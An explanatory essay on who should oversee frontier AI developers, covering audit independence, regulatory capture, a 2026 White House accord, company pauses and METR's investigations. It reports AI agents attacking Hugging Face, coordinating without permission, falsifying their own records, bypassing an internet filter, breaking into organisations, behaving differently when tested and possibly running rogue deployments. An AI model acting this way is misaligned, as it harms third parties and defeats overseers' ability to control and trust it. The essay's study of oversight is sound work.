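# Who should hold monitoring and enforcement authority over frontier AI developers

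## What authority over an AI developer consists of

Oversight of frontier AI developers means checking how companies build, use and release the most advanced AI systems. Possible overseers include the companies' own staff, evaluators they hire, rival firms, licensed auditors, government agencies and an international inspectorate. People who disagree about which of them should have authority often mean different things by "authority", because it covers several powers that separate bodies can hold.

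A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of these companies, limits the term to developers of general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Its definition includes firms that substantially extend an existing model as well as firms that train one from scratch. Laws tend to use quantities that an official can count, such as the computing power used in training, or the company's revenue or spending. Brundage and colleagues prefer capability because it bears more directly on risk, but someone has to measure it.

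### Training, internal use and release

During training, a developer runs vast amounts of data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. An overseer who intervenes at this stage can prevent a dangerous model from being created, but has little evidence to act on. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), an early case for government regulation of the field, warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected.

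Internal use begins when the company uses a model for its own research, programming or testing. Customers don't see the model, and an overseer with authority only over products has no reason to examine it. Brundage and colleagues expect that developers might deploy certain dangerous systems only internally, in which case tests of public products would miss them.

Release is the easiest point to regulate because the company has to do something visible, but it is also late. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and even a model that stays on the company's servers can become riskier as users find new ways to extend it. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted intervention during development, at deployment and afterwards.

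The question became pressing in the summer of 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. That September, Aditya Sinha wrote in The New Indian Express that the incident was central to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who asked for outside evaluators to have employee-like access at every frontier developer. By the end of the month, leading companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

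### Five powers under one word

"Oversight" runs together the powers to see, to judge against a standard, to publish, to halt and to punish.

Overseers can have different degrees of access to a developer's models. A tester with black-box access can only send the model questions and read its answers, while one with white-box access can also examine the weights, architecture and training data. Neither kind of access reveals a model that the company has not disclosed. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose compute accounting, which means tracking a company's use of computing power closely enough to detect an undisclosed training run, though they concede that this is technically hard. They grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice, and at the highest an auditor could rule out material deception by the company. In January 2026 they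 considered the upper two levels not yet feasible. If they were right, even an overseer with an unlimited legal right to inspect the company would have had to take part of its account on trust.

An auditor needs requirements against which to judge a developer. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards bodies publish for testing and certification, defines an audit as gathering information and evaluating it objectively against requirements specified beforehand. Frontier AI has no generally accepted set of requirements that is detailed enough for this, according to Brundage and colleagues. An auditor can use the developer's own safety policy instead, but then the developer has chosen the requirements it is judged against. Anderljung and colleagues treated setting standards as a separate building block of regulation, alongside giving regulators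 visibility and securing compliance.

An overseer may have access to a lot of information but be allowed to publish very little of it. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments of AI models are done under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and that the public sometimes does not learn even the evaluator's name. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of how a safeguard fails also shows people how to defeat it. Brundage and colleagues propose a redacted report for the public and a complete one for the company's board and, in some cases, regulators.

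Halting authority is the right to stop or delay a training run, an internal use or a release. Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences for deploying frontier models and possibly for developing them. A licence requirement makes the developer wait for approval, while a power to issue stop orders requires the overseer to notice a problem and act in time. Punishment by fine, order or loss of a licence usually comes after the harm. Sinha makes this point about legal liability, though he considers it the right instrument for damage to outsiders.

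The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test models. Both found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then corrected them. The institutes could examine and judge the models, but testing did not in itself give either institute the power to hold back a release.

Proposals for governing AI distribute the powers very differently. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji et al., 2025) separates the question of who governs from what is governed and how, and applies this framework to five American proposals. In OpenAI's 2023 plan, the company's own teams did most of the oversight, a board shared with Microsoft dealt with deployment, and outsiders served only as testers. A general weakness of internal overseers is that the company that creates them can abolish them, and OpenAI has since disbanded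 one of the teams named in its plan. Another 2023 plan, from the AI Now Institute and two other advocacy groups, gave enforcement to federal agencies and called for public audits by independent auditors with full access to data.

### Who counts as a third party

ISO/IEC vocabulary defines first-party review as review by the organisation that makes the thing under review. Review by the maker's owners or investors also counts as first-party, as does review by an outside consultant who acts on the maker's behalf and under its control. Second-party review comes from someone with a user's interest in the thing, typically a purchaser. Third-party review comes from someone who is independent of the maker and has no user's interest. Regulators who protect consumers are second parties because they represent users.

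Writers on AI have not kept to this scheme, and they classify the same auditor differently. Suppose a developer hires an outside firm to examine its models. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of AI audit policy, would call this a third-party audit if the firm is ostensibly independent and the developer hired it specifically for the audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) would call the firm an "external" auditor and reserve "third-party" for those the developer does not hire, such as regulators and journalists. *AI auditing* (2024) would call it an internal auditor because it has a contract with the developer.

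So readers can learn very little from the phrase "third-party evaluation" in a company's announcement. The ISO/IEC test seems the soundest of these tests because it is based on control, regardless of the contract's legal form. It is also the hardest for outsiders to apply, since public documents rarely show who has control.

### Independence, impartiality and competence

Independence is freedom from another's control or authority, and impartiality is objectivity about the result. Either can exist without the other. A campaign group that has never taken money from a developer may have decided in advance that the developer is guilty, and a conscientious employee of the developer may report exactly what the tests found.

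The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, also distinguishes independence of mind from independence of appearance in *Updating Government Auditing Standards*. An auditor who has a loan under a federal programme should not audit that programme, however honest the auditor is. This rule will exclude some people who would have judged fairly. The case for it is that outsiders cannot observe an auditor's state of mind, so they have only visible ties to go by when deciding whether to believe a report. GAO asks its own staff to attest to their independence every two weeks.

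Competence is a separate requirement, and in frontier AI it often conflicts with independence, because many of the people who understand these systems best hold shares in the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues fear that excluding them all would leave too few qualified auditors. They would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company under audit, let other team members disclose what they hold, and use recent employees as subcontractors for narrow technical tasks. They admit that a lead auditor could get around these limits by signing the audit while a subcontractor does the real work. Disclosure lets readers discount the findings, but it doesn't remove an auditor's financial motive to favor the company.

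### Seven conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest is a stake or relationship that gives an overseer a reason to judge on something other than the evidence. The most familiar example is payment by the inspected firm. It helps to set a fee that doesn't depend on the verdict, but an auditor may still expect the next contract to depend on a favourable one. Rules elsewhere often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues think AI auditors may find it difficult to stay below such limits because there are so few frontier developers. They want progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors.

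Depending on a developer for access has the same effect as depending on it for money. An evaluator that needs early access to unreleased models risks losing that access if it embarrasses the developer, even if it refuses all fees.

An overseer that also sells the developer software, computing power or advice has revenue at stake beyond any inspection fees, perhaps much more than the fees themselves. It may also end up reviewing its own work, for instance by testing safeguards that it helped to design. GAO calls this the self-review threat, meaning that an auditor who has provided other services may fail to evaluate their results properly.

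When staff move between audit firms and developers, the moves create friendships between people at the two, and auditors who hope to work for a developer have a reason to avoid offending it. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in either direction, but accept that long ones could be prohibitive in such a small profession.

An inspector that competes with the inspected firm has reason to find fault, prolong the inquiry and learn what it can. Companies negotiating a merger deal with part of this problem through "clean teams", people who may read confidential material but stay out of decisions in which it would create a conflict. Clean teams protect secrets but do much less about a rival's interest in a harsh verdict.

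A public body has a conflict of interest when the law or the government of the day also expects it to promote the industry it oversees, because each adverse finding works against that goal. This conflict can exist without a financial tie to any developer, so a register of interests would not reveal it. The closest entries in GAO's list are undue influence, meaning pressure from outside the audit organisation, and bias arising from political or other convictions.

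### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the state in which a regulator serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. The classic source is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase there. Stigler, an economist, argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation and benefits most from it. In his account, an industry wants the state's power to compel people, which no firm has, chiefly to keep out competitors. It prefers this to a cash subsidy, which would attract newcomers who take a share of it. As an example of control over entry, Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new trunk airline start since 1938.

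He argues that voters tolerate this because each loses little from any one favour and has no reason to study it. The industry gains a great deal and can reward politicians with votes and money.

Stigler's main evidence was the weight limits that American states imposed on lorries in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to them. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a lorry that served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on one that served two or more and so competed with the train. Across 48 states, limits were looser where farmers owned many lorries, where roads were good, and where railway hauls were long, which made lorries less of a threat to the railways. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel lorries and only a quarter for six-wheel ones. Stigler described the results of a second test, on occupational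 licensing, as not robust.

Stigler advised researchers to deduce a policy's true purpose from its actual effects. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter criticises this reasoning more than the data. In *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022), he argues that an impartial regulator can still end up favouring large, old firms, because it has more data on them and so is less uncertain about their next product. He adds that the drug companies with most to gain from the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 fought both.

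The objection also applies to AI. Almost any demanding licence would suit the companies rich enough to comply, and that alone does not prove that they wrote it or that the public gets nothing from it. A record of who asked for the rule and who later weakened it would be better evidence. Carpenter and David Moss call it "corrosive capture" when an agency weakens a rule meant to serve the public. Still, a good part of Stigler's account holds. The economist Sam Peltzman, in the same collection, accepts that industries often resist new regulation, but observes that once an agency exists, they usually have a prominent part in what it does.

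### Six questions for any overseer

Stigler also drew a practical lesson. Economists had long denounced the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railways, for siding with them. He thought it useless to preach to the commissioners. Anyone who wanted a different commission would have to change its political support and reward its members for something other than their services to the carriers. The same approach to AI means examining an overseer's position before its good intentions, with six questions:

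- Who appoints it? Whoever can also dismiss it, or decline to renew its contract, has a hold over it without ever using the power.
- Who pays it, and could the payer stop?
- What can it see? The answer should cover models in training and in internal use as well as those on sale.
- What may it publish, and who can remove passages first?
- What can it stop: a training run, an internal use, a release, or none of these?
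- What else does it want? It may be after contracts, jobs for its staff, an advantage over a rival or the success of a national industry.

Amodei's essay cites bank supervision in support of placing evaluators inside AI companies, a comparison Sinha disputes. A bank examiner works for the supervisor. The evaluator in Amodei's scheme would come in at the developer's invitation and under the developer's contract, and the developer would keep a "narrow" power to redact the findings. Both might work inside the firm and read its confidential files, but the developer could decline to renew the evaluator's contract, a power the bank does not have over its examiner.

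## Companies policing themselves: the White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to control the risks of their own frontier models and to hire outsiders to examine those controls. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Kumari's *US AI accord* describes an executive order from the same day that directs federal agencies to use the term wherever the law allows.

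The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, several others attended the meeting but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Lisa Su of AMD. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball took the accord to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation for the major developers.

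### The four layers

The first layer is the company's own controls. During training and deployment, the company should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended. According to the National Law Review, a legal publication, the dangers the accord picks out are cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter computer systems in ways nobody intended. Covering training is significant because rules about products usually apply much later. It is less clear whether the accord covers internal use, since a company could read "deployment" to mean deployment to customers only.

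An internal team then checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes known problems. Such a team could in principle see everything, including models the public has never heard of. But management appoints and pays its members and can dissolve the team.

In the third layer, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls and monitoring work as intended. The company chooses this auditor and presumably pays for the audit.

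Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports from the internal team and the external auditor, and should make sure the company deals with what they found. In American corporate practice, an independent director is usually someone who has no job at the company and no significant business with it. Owning the company's shares does not normally disqualify anyone.

In ISO/IEC terms, the company's controls, internal team and board committee all count as first-party review. The external auditor is a third party only if the company has no control over it, and the accord has no rule to ensure this.

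### What the accord leaves out

The accord contains no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise the companies. The National Law Review also found nothing in it on auditors' qualifications or independence, how they should test, or whether anyone must publish the results. The government has no part in choosing or approving auditors. The signatories will meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Until they agree on some, an auditor can only measure a company against controls that the company designed. After that, the auditor can use standards that the company wrote with its largest rivals. Under Stigler's theory, such standards would tend to be expensive for newcomers to meet, though it is too early to know whether these will be.

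Avani Desai (2026) rightly points out in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One evaluator might agree to a narrow scope, find nothing wrong within it, and leave customers believing that the whole system is safe. Another might have helped to design the controls it examines, which is GAO's self-review threat. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. She runs Schellman, a firm that sells assessments of this kind, so stricter rules about who may carry them out could bring it business.

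None of the four layers includes a stated right to stop anything. If an auditor reports a serious fault, the committee should see that the company fixes it, but the accord does not prescribe how, or require the company to hold back the model in the meantime. Each company's management and board therefore keep the authority to halt a training run or a release.

### What the companies did with the power to stop

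OpenAI and Anthropic had both used that authority in the months before the signing.

OpenAI's first halts followed the attack on Hugging Face of 11–13 July, which Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a then-unreleased model, had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

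On 18 August OpenAI said that it had also paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for successful actions. This pause lasted two weeks and covered training aimed at deployment. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had kept its largest planned run of this type on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI decided what to stop and when to start again. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published its own investigation of the attack two days before the large run began. But the United States has no licensing system for training runs, so OpenAI did not need a regulator to approve its new safeguards.

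On 20 September an agent in a training run slipped past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use, according to the Press Trust of India in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press attributed the pause instead to incidents during the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. An outsider would therefore have had to establish what the problem was before judging whether the pause fitted it. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which left the decision to OpenAI alone.

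The best evidence that year in favour of self-policing came a few days later. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The accord, which the companies signed the day after the news broke, would not have allowed an outsider to force this decision. Shelving a release also does not necessarily end a model's use inside the company.

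Anthropic's halts also came after a breach. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, Anthropic wrote that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. Again the company made the decision, and readers of the post could not check that the work had stopped. Embedded evaluators, such as METR's at Anthropic, might be able to check such a pause if their contract lets them see the training work.

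By then Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules by which it matches safeguards to a model's dangers, until version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Outsiders could read the new policy and object, but they could not hold Anthropic to its earlier pledge. Under the earlier version, the board approved changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the Trust had a right to be heard but could not veto them.

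### How far boards and trusts can restrain management

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's main structural check on itself. Its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, elect some of its directors. They choose their own successors, so management does not appoint them. But in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic explained that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

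In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) write that directors appointed by the trust now hold a majority on the board. They call the trust "genuinely innovative", but object that its governing agreement is not public, that trustees serve terms of only one year, and that few people understand the shareholders' powers to override it.

The trust's influence on any particular model is indirect. It can choose directors, who can overrule or replace the chief executive, but this is a slow way to stop a training run. The trust's record is also hard to assess because it works almost entirely out of public view. Anthropic dropped the pause pledge while the trust was in place, and the trustees may have agreed with the change or objected and lost.

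OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power, because it can require safety measures up to and including a halt to a model's release. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Delaware's attorney general made this power one of her terms for accepting OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, so a public official had some say in the design of a company's internal overseer. Under those terms, the committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the foundation's board but was only an observer on the company's. The foundation's board chooses the committee's members and can replace them.

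Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until it had dealt with a problem. He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. This makes it hard to tell whether the committee or management initiated OpenAI's halts in 2026. Knowing that would help considerably in judging whether the committee works.

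A board with full legal power over management can also fail to make its decisions hold. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back in the job within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so the directors on any independent committee keep their seats only as long as he accepts them.

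### The conditions set by two Oversight Board members

Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos belong to Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 to review its decisions about what people may post on its platforms. In July 2026, before the accord, they described what an overseer created by an AI company would need. They are recommending their own institution's model, but they also have years of experience working within it.

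Their first condition is a body whose members are independent and come from different parts of the world. It must be able to make binding decisions, and the company must respond publicly to its non-binding recommendations. The company must not be able to withdraw the body's funding or choose its members. They also want members to serve fixed, staggered terms and be removable only for cause. Second, the body needs standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience. The Oversight Board uses international human rights law. Third, the body must publish its decisions and the reasons for them, and the public must be able to see how it reached each decision and what the company did in response.

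The accord meets almost none of these conditions. The auditor makes no binding decisions and has no protected funding, and nothing prevents a company from replacing it after a bad report. The board committee has more authority, since directors can instruct management, but the accord does not fix its members' terms or restrict their removal. The companies will write the standards, and they need not publish the audits or respond to them in public. The accord does at least give the auditor a route to the board that does not depend on management alone.

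Yoshino and Lemos cite the Oversight Board's record as evidence that such a body can work. The Board has issued more than 200 decisions, and its orders to leave up or take down content bind Meta. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about three quarters of its more than 300 recommendations, wholly or in part. This shows that a large company will accept outside decisions on individual posts, which cost it little. A decision to hold back a flagship model could cost a developer far more. It might also be needed within hours, too quickly for a published opinion, so the same body would probably need an emergency power to order a temporary stop and give its reasons later.

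### Stopping together

A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to overtake it. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers pause together to reduce this disadvantage. Developers would test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes or helping to make biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it and would tell the other developers, directly or through a third party. The others would then pause work on similar models, restrict access to any already in use and hold back related research. Everyone would resume once they had analysed the capability and put precautions in place.

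Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. In the loosest, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree beforehand to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, who all agree to pause if one model fails. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pauses. Without such a law or a contract, the scheme has no enforcement and relies on the developers' goodwill.

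The proposal did not specify how dangerous a model must be to fail or how alike two models must be to count as similar, and both questions would cause disputes. Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement among rivals to hold back products can look like a cartel. Alaga and Schuett suggest that passing the warnings through a third party, such as a shared auditor, could reduce this problem.

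The accord contains no shared trigger for slowing down. On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and Altman agreed that it needed to slow down. Three days later Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). If even one large developer refuses to join, the others have a reason not to stop.

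### Knowledge and speed against commercial pressure

The best argument for self-policing is that the companies know more about their systems than anyone else. The National Law Review points out that detailed technical rules could soon be out of date, while a duty to have effective controls, and to have someone test them, might last longer. A company can also act at once. OpenAI stopped a training run in September without first having to persuade a court or an agency. Legislation takes years, and even Yoshino and Lemos, who think it necessary, want other institutions to act in the meantime.

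Some people also worry that a government with the power to halt AI models could use it against a company it disliked. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the Cato Institute (a libertarian think tank), Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as in many ways a positive step but noted that it left other questions of AI governance unanswered.

The reply is that a company has most to lose from a halt when its model is very capable and a competitor is close behind, which is also when a halt may be most needed. Anthropic openly followed this logic in February, when it changed its policy so that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead. OpenAI and Anthropic did stop valuable work in the summer and autumn while they were competing hard, which counts against the extreme form of this view. But most of their halts came after agents had attacked or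 probed other organisations, when the companies also had their reputations to protect. These halts are weaker evidence of what a developer would do if only its own staff knew of a danger and a rival was about to release a similar model.

Self-policing therefore looks better suited to finding faults than to deciding what to do about them. An internal team doesn't need to wait for access, and its tests can catch a problem before outsiders can. But if the company decides to stop, it bears the losses, while much of the harm from continuing may fall on others.

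### Progress by December 2026

Two months after the signing, the companies had agreed on dates for most of their commitments. Their representatives met members of the White House's AI task force on 3 December. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force had adopted its charter in October, with 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the White House's account of the December meeting. By 31 December, each company was to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies were to have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

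The meeting gave the government a way to ask about progress, but the accord contained no penalty for missing a deadline. The deadlines were also oddly ordered, with companies to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for the controls were due. Each company would therefore choose its auditor, and could settle the scope of the audit, before those standards had to be ready.

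## Evaluators chosen by the company: METR at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI had already worked for years with an outside evaluator, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), when they signed the accord. METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It doesn't charge the two companies for its assessments, but the developer decides whether to let METR in, which records to show it and, to varying degrees, what it may publish.

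### From informal tests to published reviews

METR began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and took its present name in December 2023, according to its publications list, *Updates*. Its early work with developers included trials on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Some people took these for audits, but METR replied that it had audited neither model and did not claim to provide meaningful oversight.

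METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements, so it had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally committed to considering its results before releasing the models. The testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on particular tasks to see what it might then be able to do), and they never had the final version. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety documentation that the final version had improvements in areas that had limited earlier versions.

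A developer can name a respected evaluator in a launch document even if the evaluator was able to do very little. Without METR's correction, readers who saw its name beside GPT-4 could easily have assumed it had approved the model.

By October 2025 METR had much better access and could publish a critique under its own name. Anthropic had written a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that help cause a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on the full text of that report, a draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams, samples of test data and interviews with key employees. METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions its argument depended on and asked it to confirm them. METR published the checklist but could not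 publish Anthropic's answers.

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on what Anthropic had cut from the published report. METR compared the two versions and found that the redactions were small and Anthropic had marked each one. They covered details such as how Anthropic filters its training data, and METR agreed that competitors could have used them. One redaction affected METR's reasoning. It removed information about how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and METR recommended that Anthropic at least summarise that information. The final report disclosed that METR had seen an estimate but did not give the figure.

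METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of misaligned reasoning "instinctually", in ways that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 and 3, and Anthropic had dealt with many of the others by revising its report. METR's private comments improved Anthropic's report, but the public saw fewer of the faults METR had found.

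METR was more critical of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. METR (2026) again saw an unredacted version and agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. The model might have behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence about the model, but a review that relies on it cannot serve as a check on the release, because the evidence existed only after Anthropic had released the model.

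METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerned another Anthropic report, drew on five passages missing from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions. METR was also gaining access at other companies, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study that used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

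METR also tested some models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. It could examine and judge a model and publish a summary, but the developer still decided whether to launch it.

### Six days at OpenAI

Before the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had begun communicating with each other without permission. About 1,200 agents used their main message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

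OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what they could and could not do. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood, was under contract to METR.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July. Six resembled questions that METR had recently published as a guide to such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' misconduct. For the period from 26 June to 13 July, the questions covered which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they hid it. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards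 had worked and whether its planned remedies were adequate. It also excluded similar message boards that agents had used in training since May. The investigators could therefore say very little about how OpenAI had managed the agents.

OpenAI initially planned a two-day visit. It gave the investigators about 80 transcripts that it had selected, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and later gave them about 200 more. In early August, the investigators asked for broader data but offered to go ahead without it if they could state the limitations. OpenAI accepted, saying the full data would take much longer to assemble.

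During a second visit the investigators checked how complete the transcripts were. In a random sample of messages from the board, they found 15 about the attack and searched for the agents that had written them, but could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity. It then invited the investigators back for a third visit and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search, some of which they already had. With these they could attribute well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. They also learned for the first time that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records.

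The investigators had no right to demand any of this. They got it because they tested the data and wrote down its weaknesses, and because OpenAI was willing to respond. If OpenAI had stopped after the first visit, the public would probably have read a report based on less than half of the evidence, although the investigators would have disclosed this.

According to The Decoder's summary of METR's own guide, a thorough investigation requires the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour. OpenAI eventually provided the transcripts, and the investigators spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. But they could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers as well, and training was outside the investigation's scope.

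METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate. It needed them because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. Analysis agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, and the investigators warned that these agents were less reliable than human researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, though another model accounted for most of the transcripts. This arrangement is uncomfortably close to GAO's self-review threat. A future investigation could reduce the problem by having a different developer's model repeat part of the analysis, if the inspected company allowed its records to be used that way.

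### What OpenAI changed in the report

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to quote 30 in the public report, and they paraphrased some of the rest and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also cut some figures, part of one agent's name, and the method behind an estimate of how much data was missing. The public report opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

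OpenAI also gave feedback on drafts four times in August. In response, the investigators made corrections and edited the report for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In a footnote, they explained that METR depends on strong working relationships with companies. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They stood by their substantive conclusions.

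The admission is valuable, and the investigators could easily have left it out. It also identifies a kind of influence that a rule about redactions cannot catch. Readers can see a redaction and ask what it removed, but they cannot tell from the published text that its emphasis was changed. In a report of about 90 pages, emphasis largely determines what journalists and legislators take away. The investigators could have let readers judge the changes by publishing the earlier drafts with only the confidential passages removed, though OpenAI might have refused.

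Still, friendly relations did not keep the report from damaging OpenAI. The report disclosed the number of agents in the attack and their attempts to falsify records, and Amodei drew on it when he called for the industry to slow down.

### The promise of employee-like access

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed replacing occasional visits of this kind with embedded evaluators, who would have continuing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. He named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator. He committed Anthropic to the scheme immediately and asked governments to require it of other developers.

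Sam Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). That month, evaluators also set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter, including independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. According to Reuters, more than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI.

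The companies had already publicly accepted the first of these conditions. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the private talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets, and that evaluators working inside one company would take its secrets to another.

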